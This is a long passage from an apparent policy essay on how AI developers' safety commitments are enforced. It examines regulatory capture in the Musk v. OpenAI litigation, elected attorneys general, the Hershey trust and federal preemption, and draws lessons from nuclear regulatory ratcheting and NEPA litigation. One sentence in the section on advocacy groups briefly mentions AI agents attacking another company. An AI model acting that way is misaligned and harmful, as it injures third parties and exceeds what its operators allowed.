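A lawsuit that slows one developer helps its competitors. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early days and left its board in 2018. He started the rival developer xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. According to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*, he argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring, remove both men, and order the return of up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of aiding the breach.

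The trial in Oakland lasted about three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not answer questions about the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

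William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that Musk's suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to the Daily Journal. Even if Savitt was right about Musk's motive, Musk hadn't captured the court, which ruled against him. American law also gives companies wide freedom to sue for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) that suing a competitor doesn't violate antitrust law unless no reasonable litigant could expect to win.

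Musk's self-interest doesn't show that his claims were false. If OpenAI did break a promise to the public, a breach was missed because of the deadline. A failed lawsuit can still cost a competitor money and take up its executives' time. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

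Rivals have also tried to influence public enforcers directly. In December 2024, Meta urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary for-profit company. A month later, Musk's lawyer asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to open OpenAI's charitable assets to competing bids. OpenAI then agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, which was part of what these rivals wanted.

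This sequence comes closer to the Carpenter and Moss standard than the lawsuit does, because it includes both deliberate action and a change in the outcome. But charities and former OpenAI employees had also objected to the conversion, and the attorneys general had their own reasons to resist it under state charity law. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it didn't see how the suit served the public interest. No public evidence shows that the rivals' letters changed the terms.

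Other businesses could try to capture an AI enforcer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of powerful groups in education, health care, law and the media. A profession that fears automation might support a halt to new models in the name of safety, regardless of the evidence about catastrophic risk.

### Elected attorneys general

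Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general. Elections can protect the public against capture by industry. In a 2003 study, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices than states with appointed ones. But an elected official also has a reason to bring popular cases and to bring them before an election.

Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general less than three weeks later. Florida, which was also about to elect one, had asked for its injunction on September 28. The timing gives some of the officials a motive but doesn't show that politics changed their decisions. Montana and West Virginia had no such election and sued the same day. The group included seven Republicans and one Democrat, and California waited until two weeks after its own election.

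The evidence of political pressure is much stronger in the case of the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. Its founder, Milton Hershey, gave control of it to a charitable trust that funds a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The trust owned about 30 percent of the shares but held more than 75 percent of the votes. Over half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, so the school's future depended heavily on the company. In July 2002, the trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake and diversify. They said the state attorney general's own staff had encouraged them to diversify.

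Residents, workers and former students protested. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it would harm the local community. He argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*. The court granted a preliminary injunction in September, and the trustees soon abandoned the sale. Fisher lost the election in November.

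Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate what the intervention cost. They use an event study, a method that separates the effect of a piece of news on a stock from the ordinary movements of the market. In its standard form, the researcher first uses past prices to estimate how the stock usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then:

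abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

R is the stock's actual return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier prices. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.5, and the market falls 2 percent on the day of an announcement. The stock would normally fall 1 percent, so if it rises 24 percent, its abnormal return is 25 percent.

Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff find an abnormal gain of more than 25 percent at the announcement and an abnormal loss of nearly 12 percent at the cancellation. They also compare Hershey with its competitors, which helps rule out industry-wide news as the cause. They conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. They estimate that it cost the trust itself about $850 million, or roughly $500,000 for each of the school's 1,700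 pupils, excluding the lost benefit of diversification.

A takeover can raise a share price without making society richer. If the buyer plans to close a factory, part of the shareholders' gain comes from the workers' loss, and if two candy companies merge and charge more, part of the gain comes from customers. The share price also doesn't include losses to the town. August Memmi, a local official in Hershey, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that the town would lose part of its identity if the company went away.

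The study also covers only one company, so unrelated news about Hershey could have distorted the result. Keeping the shares worked out well. By mid-2005, after a two-for-one split, each share from 2002 had become two worth more than $60 apiece. That makes the trustees' retreat look less disastrous for the school, though it doesn't refute the estimate, which concerns what investors expected in 2002. Even the Philanthropy Roundtable article, which calls Fisher's handling of the case outrageous, concedes that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale.

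The Hershey case comes closer to proof of capture than any of the AI cases. The trust's purpose was to support poor children, which gives a fairly clear measure of the public interest. Fisher put the town's interests first, after local people had campaigned openly for that result. A lawyer who organized the protests told the *New York Times* afterward that "our cash cow is safe". But there is no proof that the campaign, rather than Fisher's own view of the law, explains his decision. If a charity's public includes the town around it, he may also have served the public interest as he understood it.

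Local interests kept their influence in Hershey, though a single case can't show a steady pattern. Pennsylvania passed a law in late 2002 that made it harder for such a trust to sell control of a company. When the food company Mondelez later tried to buy Hershey, it offered to move to the town and take the Hershey name, according to Just Food.

Attorneys general have the same kind of power over the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. When Bonta announced the restructuring terms in October 2025, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions. This protects local jobs and tax revenue, which have little to do with benefiting humanity as a whole. But it may also help California supervise the company, so the commitment alone doesn't show that local politics distorted the deal.

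### Federal efforts to displace state enforcement

National politicians can take enforcement power away from the states. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, the administration could also withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

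Colorado was an early target. In 2024 it passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that unfairly disadvantage certain groups. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued to block the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

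In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this. By then, Colorado had repealed the law the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry gets rules weakened or removed. They note that federal officials have often deregulated through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

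In the Colorado episode, policy clearly shifted, and a company that gained from the shift acted openly. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the state had postponed it once before Trump's order. The lawsuits may have hastened a retreat that Colorado would have made anyway. The law also dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, so the episode is only indirect evidence about enforcing safety frameworks.

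Congress could do more to displace that enforcement than the president or an agency can. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

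Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. California, New York and Illinois regulate the same subjects. In November, Trahan called for a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules as Democrats prepare to take control of the House in January.

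A national standard could serve the public even if developers lobbied for it, because it could prevent conflicting orders from different states. The evidence of capture would be stronger if Congress removed the states' power to enforce and left no federal enforcer with comparable powers. It would be weaker if Congress set a minimum standard, funded its enforcement and let the states impose stricter rules.

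### Advocacy groups and their funders

An advocacy group that sues depends on donors rather than voters. Those donors may care about a different danger from the one in the lawsuit, or have a financial interest in the outcome. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a major source of money for AI safety work, and was an early investor in Anthropic. A group with such a donor might hesitate to sue Anthropic, or might prefer rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals.

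In 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the program drew attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes. The program was meant to bring technical knowledge into government, which badly needed it. Bordelon showed who paid the fellows, but not that they had moved policy away from the public interest.

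OpenAI has suspected critics of serving a rival. In 2025, it used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, about their funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. A shared opponent is weak evidence of shared funding. A small group may also drop a sound complaint if making it leads to a demand for records that is expensive to answer.

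Outsiders often can't check who funds a group. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to name their major donors to the attorney general. The ruling protects donors from harassment but also makes it harder to find out whether a competitor is paying for a lawsuit.

Legal fees can also influence which cases a group brings. California courts can order a losing defendant to pay the lawyers of a private party whose case brought the public a significant benefit. This lets groups with little money bring good cases. It may also tempt their lawyers to accept a settlement that pays them well but changes little at the company, leaving a real breach uncorrected.

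Money can also encourage suits against safety measures. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Winning plaintiffs in federal antitrust cases can collect three times their losses plus legal fees. If the companies coordinated only to gain time for safety work, a win for the plaintiffs could punish them for beneficial conduct.

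A group that depends on donations also has a reason to choose cases that attract attention. A suit to freeze five famous companies attracts more news coverage than a complaint about one missing test. Both groups and attorneys general have focused mainly on OpenAI, the best-known developer, which may reflect a desire for publicity. But they could also have focused on OpenAI because it has an enormous number of users and its agents attacked another company. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare how the same groups responded when a less famous developer broke a similar promise.

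## Did nuclear safety rules only tighten, and what did that cost?

People who doubt that outsiders can regulate a new technology well often point to American nuclear power. They say regulators tightened the rules for reactors after every new worry and never loosened them, until utilities could no longer afford to build. Critics call this pattern ratcheting.

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) finds that the cost of building a nuclear plant rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for plants begun in 1966 or 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 or 1975, in 1982 dollars and including interest. Utilities ordered 13 reactors after 1975 and had canceled or indefinitely deferred all of them by 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Rising costs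 were one reason, and another was that demand for electricity was growing at less than half its earlier pace.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed American reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. A utility needed one license to build a plant and another to run it.

### How a ratchet works

The tightening process starts with a new safety concern. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire spread to cables that controlled both the main safety systems and their backups. The NRC responded with rules on fire barriers and on the distance between main and backup cables.

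A new rule like this costs little before construction starts. At a half-built plant, moving a cable can mean tearing out finished work and redesigning whatever is in the new route. Even small changes were slow. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes an account of what happened when two parts interfered with each other at California's Diablo Canyon plant. At an ordinary power plant, the crew would have fixed the problem on the spot. At Diablo Canyon, someone had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer, draw the change and get it approved, which took days or weeks. There were thousands of such changes.

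Delay then adds interest, because a utility borrows heavily to build a plant and earns nothing from it until it runs. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which interest and rising component prices add 30 percent to the basic cost of a plant that takes eight years to build, after adjusting for general inflation. If the plant takes 12 years, they add 48 percent, making it about 14 percent more expensive than the eight-year plant. A longer project also gives regulators more time to issue new rules before the plant is finished.

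Finally, nobody removes the rule. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 plants $10 million, and experience suggests it prevents nothing. An official who repeals it saves the industry $1 billion but receives none of the money, and will have to explain the repeal to Congress if an accident follows. An official who keeps the rule faces no such hearing, because the public never sees the plants that utilities decided not to build. Utilities that have already complied can't recover what they spent, so they also have little reason to campaign for repeal.

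### The case against the regulator

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favored nuclear power, made the best-known version of this argument in a 1990 book chapter, later reposted online as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). He reported that between the early and late 1970s, regulation increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. He estimated that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

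Cohen took his figures for materials from earlier work, possibly a 1980 estimate by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. IFP says that in this estimate the materials for a plant generally rose by 25 to 50 percent between the early 1970s and 1980, and all four of Cohen's figures fall within that range. But the figures don't show why plants needed more materials, and increases of this size could not have quadrupled the cost by themselves.

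Labor grew much faster, from 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt for a typical plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due to open between 1982 and 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Some of those hours went into documenting and redoing work to satisfy the NRC, so the increase in labor fits Cohen's argument better than the tonnage of steel does.

A survey of electric utilities gives more direct evidence. Golay and Saragossi (1978), in *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, attributed an average of 50 percent of construction delays, or 15 months, to redesign and rework that the NRC imposed. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that each month of delay during construction added $10.6 million to the cost of a large reactor. At that rate,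 a 15-month delay would add about $160 million.

The utilities had a reason to blame the regulator for delays to their own projects. Ehrlich compared target dates with actual ones and found that about two-thirds of the total delay in licensing and construction had causes that regulatory reform would not have addressed. Falling demand for electricity and difficulty raising money caused the longest delays, together adding more than a year to the average project. Safety and environmental questions at the NRC typically added about six months.

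Golay and Saragossi considered ratcheting the inevitable result of how the industry had chosen to commercialize reactors, and did not conclude that the regulator had been inefficient. Utilities often began construction before the design was complete, so engineers and regulators discovered problems in plants already under construction.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules?

Golay and Saragossi believed that interest was the main reason for the rapid rise in costs and that the cost of building a plant, apart from interest and inflation, was leveling off. But many of the plants were unfinished in 1978, and utilities badly underestimated what they would cost. With eight more years of data, the Energy Information Administration found that about 75 percent of the real increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment. The rest came from interest and from the rising prices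 of these inputs during construction.

The agency could not determine how much of the extra labor and material resulted from new rules and how much from poor management, but it found that utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* reports that contractors were often reimbursed for their costs and paid a fee on top, which gave them little reason to economize. The same page illustrates the burden of quality control with a requirement that workers calibrate the automatic cutoffs on their impact wrenches twice a day.

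Plants under the same federal regulator also differed widely in cost. In 1984, the Shoreham plant on Long Island was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840. In 1987 figures from Bernard Cohen's own chapter, labor cost 2.3 times as much at a typical plant as at the best ones, and field supervision almost five times as much. Rules alone can't explain gaps this large. The comparison is imperfect, because Shoreham faced fierce local opposition, and plants that fell behind schedule had to meet new rules that faster ones avoided.

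Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. They first found that, across 107 American plants, costs excluding interest more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. This happened even when utilities repeated a standard design. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

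A study of cost accounts for one type of reactor found that indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. The basic reactor design had not changed, so most of the extra money went into managing and checking the work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting construction. About 40 percent came from other declines in performance on site, such as falling morale and missing tools, and about 30 percent from research and design changes. In a survey from the earlier part of this period, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often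 because they were waiting for materials or for another crew to get out of the way.

IFP treats the 30 percent as a minimum for what regulation added to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. But the figure covers only one building, over a longer period, and that building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant. The figure could also be too low, because some of the design changes were made for safety and because constant rule changes can hurt morale and disrupt schedules. Productivity fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the NRC to demand many changes.

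In 1982, John Crowley and Jerry Griffith compared the materials and labor used in successive plants and concluded that the increases did not come directly from the regulations. The regulations could still have had a large indirect effect. If a rule required a stronger pipe support, a nervous utility might order one even stronger than required, hire people to document it, and start again when the rule changed. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise traced the growth in labor to a combination of stricter rules, quality checks and managers' responses to both.

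Construction costs also rose in France and Germany, which suggests that the NRC was not the only cause. But Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model, and that Japanese costs stayed level between 1980 and 2011. South Korea's reported costs fell steadily, but the figures come from its utility and no independent auditor has checked them. The countries that did best combined steady policy with repeated designs and experienced builders, so comparing countries can't isolate the effect of the rules.

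The American record therefore supports part of the critics' case. Rule changes during construction raised costs substantially, but Cohen blames the regulator too much when he claims that ratcheting quadrupled them.

### Did citizens delay the licenses?

Members of the public could formally oppose a license by becoming intervenors, which let them submit evidence and question witnesses at the hearings. The industry accused intervenors of using the process to cause delay.

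Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, tested this accusation against the records of 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. Intervenors almost never changed a plant. Well-funded groups with lawyers won major concessions on only 4 percent of the issues they raised, four in all. Two concerned procedure, and the other two forced utilities to install cooling towers.

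Yet some objections were associated with long delays. Cohen compared permits that utilities applied for in the same year and estimated how much longer the review took when intervenors raised each kind of issue. She later published lower estimates, which Benson (2022) reports in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*.

| Issue raised | Extra months (thesis) | Extra months (published article) |
|---|---|---|
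| Safety in a major accident | 18.3 | 11.2 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Adequacy of the environmental review | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Procedural objections | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The longest delays occurred when intervenors asked about catastrophic accidents, even though the licensing boards always ruled that such questions were outside their authority. Procedural objections caused no delay that Cohen could detect, although they should have caused the longest delays if intervenors had been stalling. Cohen concluded that the regulator's own staff were unsure how much accident risk was acceptable and took longer when someone raised the subject.

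In the thesis, each extra month of delay still added almost 1 percent to the cost of a plant, and the average delay in cases with a well-funded intervenor added about 10 percent. Cohen argued that the public got a closer safety review from the staff in return. Her method can't rule out that intervenors raised accident questions most often at plants with real problems, where the review would have been slow anyway.

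*Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a report from the same Caltech research program, blames intervenors more. It finds that general changes they had brought about, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards, were the main cause of rising costs after 1970. Both findings can be true, because intervenors rarely won an argument about a particular plant but helped change the rules for all plants through national hearings and lawsuits. One such lawsuit, the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, forced the AEC to study environmental effects more thoroughly.

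### When the regulator was too lenient

From 1954, the law required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, which made the agency reluctant to find fault with reactors. In the mid-1960s, it updated an earlier study of the consequences of a severe accident and found that they could be much worse. It did not publish the results until 1973.

The commission's safety staff also had to consider what a strict decision would do to the industry. In 1972, Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official, proposed that the AEC stop accepting a type of containment that relies on a pool of water to absorb steam. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but replied that adopting it "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC went on licensing the design. Reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had an early version, and their containments leaked radioactive material after the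 2011 tsunami. A different containment might also have failed after such a long loss of power, but Hendrie's reply shows that the AEC had reasons other than engineering for keeping the design.

That same year, the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling, the system meant to keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal supply of water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had questioned whether the system would work. The hearings lasted about 18 months, and critics accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating its own engineers who had doubts. The AEC then adopted stricter standards and applied them to existing reactors. Congress split up the agency soon afterward and gave safety regulation to the new NRC.

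Some of the tightening in the 1970s corrected years of leniency. According to IFP, regulators had not considered earthquakes in reactor design until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. Someone who only counts new rules would record this as ratcheting, even though the earlier rules had left out a serious danger.

Making a separate agency responsible for safety did not end the problem. In 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. After the owner objected, the agency let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had waited largely to limit the owner's financial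 losses.

### Did closer scrutiny make plants safer?

The money spent on stricter review was wasted if it did not make reactors safer. Benson compared 115 reactors by the number of safety incidents they had to report between 1984 and 2020. Reactors that had a longer review before receiving an operating license had fewer incidents. A 1 percent longer review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents per month.

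The difference adds up over the large changes of the 1970s. The average operating license review grew from about 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to about 82 months for applications filed after it, 3.9 times as long. Benson's estimate implies that incidents would fall to 58 percent of their earlier rate (3.9⁻⁰·⁴).

Other kinds of scrutiny showed no such link. Reactors that waited longer for a construction permit, or faced heavier intervention by state governments in their licensing, did not have fewer incidents. Benson suspects states often objected for political reasons or because they thought people couldn't evacuate the area, which had little to do with how well the plant ran.

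Benson doesn't claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. The study accounts for a reactor's age, size and builder's experience, among other things, but careful utilities might have had both longer reviews and fewer incidents. Most of these incidents were minor, and meltdowns are too rare for this method to measure. Still, the evidence counts against the view that all the extra regulation had achieved nothing, which Bernard Cohen reported hearing from people in the industry.

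### The slow switch to digital controls

Rules can also make a plant less safe by keeping old equipment in place. Most American reactors started out with analog controls, whose parts have since become hard to replace. Digital systems can check themselves for faults and give operators better information. However, a plant normally runs several copies of its safety controls so that one can fail without causing harm. If all the copies use the same software, one bug could disable them all at once.

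From the early 1990s, the NRC asked plants to show that they could cope with such a failure, often by adding a different kind of backup. In January 2008, Duke Energy applied to give its Oconee plant in South Carolina digital protection systems, which shut down a reactor automatically when something goes wrong. The NRC approved the change two years later, and Oconee became the first American plant to make a full conversion. Diablo Canyon's owner applied for a similar upgrade in 2011 and waited until December 2016 for approval. By then it had announced that it would close the plant, so it had little reason to install the new system.

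Other owners watched these cases and kept repairing their analog equipment. Their caution doesn't appear in the NRC's records because they never applied for upgrades. The NRC's slow reviews may have prevented a serious software failure, and no accident shows that the delay was harmful. But the agency had no duty to speed up good upgrades comparable to its clear duty to prevent bad ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually loosened its approach. A new procedure in 2018 let owners get approval earlier in the design process, and the Waterford plant in Louisiana received permission for a smaller digital upgrade in 2021 after about 13 months. In 2023, the commissioners gave plants more freedom to use risk analysis instead of automatically adding a different backup.

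### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that already has a license or is under construction. In 1970, at the start of the decade when critics say ratcheting was worst, the AEC adopted a rule to limit backfits. The rule had little effect, partly because the agency's staff could get changes without issuing a formal order. When they found a utility's safety report inadequate, they asked for amendments. The utility could refuse and hope that the commissioners would grant the license anyway, but Benson notes that utilities routinely complied.

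The NRC rewrote its backfit rule in 1985. To impose a backfit, the agency must now normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip the cost test if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or brings a plant into compliance with an existing requirement. A federal appeals court struck down the new rule in 1987 because it seemed to let the agency weigh costs even for changes needed for adequate protection. The NRC corrected this in 1988, and the court upheld the revised version.

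In a simplified form, the safety benefit of a backfit is:

benefit = Δp × T × D × v

Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, and T is the number of years the plant will keep running. D is the total radiation dose, in person-rem, that an accident would give the surrounding population, and v is the value the agency places on avoiding one person-rem, which is $5,200 in its current guidance. Suppose a change reduces the yearly chance by 1 in 100,000 at a plant with 30 years left, and an accident would cause a dose of 5 million person-rem. The benefit is 0.00001 × 30 × 5,000,000 × $5,200, or $7.8 million. A $5 million change would pass, but a $20 million change would need other benefits, such as avoided property damage.

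It is hard to tell how much the 1985 rule accomplished. New guides on reactor design and construction peaked in 1973, when the AEC's staff published 36, and the pace had already slowed by 1979. Few reactors were still under construction by the time the rule was working properly. Individual cases show that it can restrain the agency. In 2015, NRC staff, without analyzing the cost, told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois to correct a supposed violation. The owner appealed, and in 2016 the agency withdrew the demand because its staff had approved the same arrangement years earlier.

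The rule can also stop a change that might have been worthwhile. After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas from certain containments. The staff calculated that the filters would cost more than their measurable benefit, but argued that the calculations left out important considerations. The commissioners declined to require filters in 2013 and ended work on the idea two years later. If one of these plants has a severe accident, that decision may prove to be a serious mistake.

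The backfit rule limits new requirements but doesn't remove old ones. The NRC has sometimes loosened or dropped those separately. In 1988, it let plants use more realistic calculations for emergency cooling. In 2003, it dropped a requirement for equipment that removed hydrogen after certain accidents, because research had shown that the equipment helped little in the accidents that mattered most. The loosening came slowly and mostly after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

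### Recent reforms

Congress tried to change the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing reactors efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. It also reduced fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors. Officials now have to answer for delay as well as accidents, which addresses the imbalance that led them to keep tightening the rules.

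In May 2025, President Trump went further and ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish a complete revision of its regulations by November 2026. He also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June, he fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

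Reviews have become faster in at least one prominent case. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming well ahead of schedule, about 18 months after accepting the application. Speed doesn't show whether a review was good, and Benson's findings give some reason to worry about shorter reviews. A fixed deadline could also hurt applicants, because staff who run out of time may have to reject a sound design. If commissioners fear losing their jobs for slowing a project, the NRC could face the same pressure the AEC did when it had to promote the industry it regulated.

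### What carries over to AI promises

Officials who enforce AI promises would face the same lopsided blame. Voters will remember if an attorney general lets a developer drop a safety test and a catastrophe follows, but few people will ever learn that an attorney general insisted on an outdated test when a better one was available. The history of digital controls suggests that developers would then stop proposing some improvements, especially if the first companies to try waited years for an answer.

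But a nuclear utility could not rewrite the NRC's rules, whereas an AI developer can revise its own safety framework under SB 53 as long as it explains the change. A developer that finds a promise too expensive can loosen it without waiting for an official to risk doing so. Under the current state laws, promises could easily become weaker over time. Ensuring that they only tighten would require something more, such as an injunction that froze a promise or a legislature that kept adding its own requirements.

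Changing a design to meet new rules is also cheaper in software than in reactor construction. A developer that has to add a safeguard may need to repeat tests or retrain part of a model, but it doesn't have to tear out concrete. It can also use its chips for other work while it waits, whereas a half-built reactor earns nothing. New requirements can often apply to the next model, which is usually only months away, so fewer projects would be caught partway through by a rule change.

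The same speed makes slow decisions more harmful. Oconee could wait two years for permission because its reactors would run for decades afterward, but an AI company that waited that long to replace a faulty test would meanwhile have used that test on several generations of models.

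## What happens when private groups can sue over environmental reviews?

Nuclear regulators tightened reactor rules mostly on their own authority, but American environmental law also lets private groups delay a project by persuading a judge that the government didn't properly study the project's environmental effects. Critics of outside enforcement cite the results as a warning about what private lawsuits could do to AI development.

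The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they carry out, fund or approve it. The agency must describe the likely harm and compare alternatives, but it can still choose a harmful option. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the law allows an "unwise" decision as long as it isn't "uninformed".

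Agencies exempt about 95 percent of their actions from detailed environmental study because those actions belong to categories that rarely do harm, and they write a short assessment for most of the rest. Fewer than 1 percent need a full environmental impact statement, according to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023). These include many of the largest highways, pipelines and power lines.

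The Act doesn't mention lawsuits, and nobody in Congress brought up court review of the studies while debating it. Private groups sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a general law that lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in federal court. An environmental group can usually establish standing through a member who lives near the site or visits it.

Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits*, describe two common, opposing views of private suits. Supporters see them as a backstop when the government is lax or hostile to environmental law, while skeptics see them as a way to obstruct and delay government action.

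### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) had little force until judges decided how strictly to read it. In December 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued rules that kept its environmental reviews narrow. Its licensing boards would consider effects other than radiation only if someone at the hearing raised them, and not at all in cases the AEC had announced before March 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met environmental standards, such as those for water quality, the AEC would not make its own assessment. It also refused to consider design changes to protect the environment at a partly built plant until the owner applied to operate it.

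The NRC explains these choices in its official history. The AEC's staff could barely keep up with the many applications, and the agency believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal. Above all, it feared that broader reviews would needlessly delay licenses.

Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, and national groups such as the Sierra Club challenged the rules. On July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the AEC. The court left final decisions to agencies but held that judges could strictly enforce the steps leading up to them. The AEC had to weigh environmental costs itself, whether or not anyone at the hearing asked, and be ready to order changes to plants already under construction. The court also rejected the AEC's plea for an orderly transition, saying the change had to go "faster than a funeral procession",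 as quoted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971).

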